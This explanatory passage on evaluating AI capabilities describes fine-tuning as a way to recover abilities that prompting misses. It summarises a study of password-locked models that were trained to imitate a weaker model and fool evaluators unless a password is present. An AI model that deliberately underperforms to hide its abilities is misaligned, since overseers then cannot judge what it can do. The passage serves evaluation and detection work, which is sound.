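If a model fails with every prompt, evaluators can fine-tune it briefly on solved examples and test it again without any in the prompt. This avoids several of the ways demonstrations do harm, because the examples change the model's weights instead of lengthening the prompt or giving the model answers to copy.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Such a model looks incompetent to an evaluator who doesn't know the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

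For MMLU, few-shot prompting failed by design. Each prompt contained one correctly solved question, and the model was trained to answer poorly after it unless the password was present. A one-shot test would therefore have missed an ability the model had.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration was often enough. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so such a large gain is good evidence that the model already had the ability. MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program.

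Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others and even on abilities locked with a different password. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the researchers could judge the quality of answers and the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

Weaker demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. Training on often incorrect solutions from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model raised the locked models above that Llama model's level but not to their full ability, and adding more of these solutions did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may therefore be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

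These results may not apply to a much larger model that fails to show an ability for some other reason, because the locked models had about 7 billion parameters and the researchers created the locks by training. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with tools, such as the Python interpreter in the physics test.

A large training run can create an ability instead of revealing one. The number of examples needed is some evidence of which happened. If performance jumps after one or a few examples and then levels off, the model probably had the ability already. A slow rise over hundreds of examples is harder to interpret, because the locked models needed that many on MMLU even though they already had the knowledge.

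Whether a fine-tuned score is relevant to the risk depends on how people can use the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights, so users can get an ability that appears after cheap training. If a company offers a model only through a chat service, the same score may overstate what users could get from the model. The company would still learn that its prompts had missed an ability that a user with a better prompt might find.
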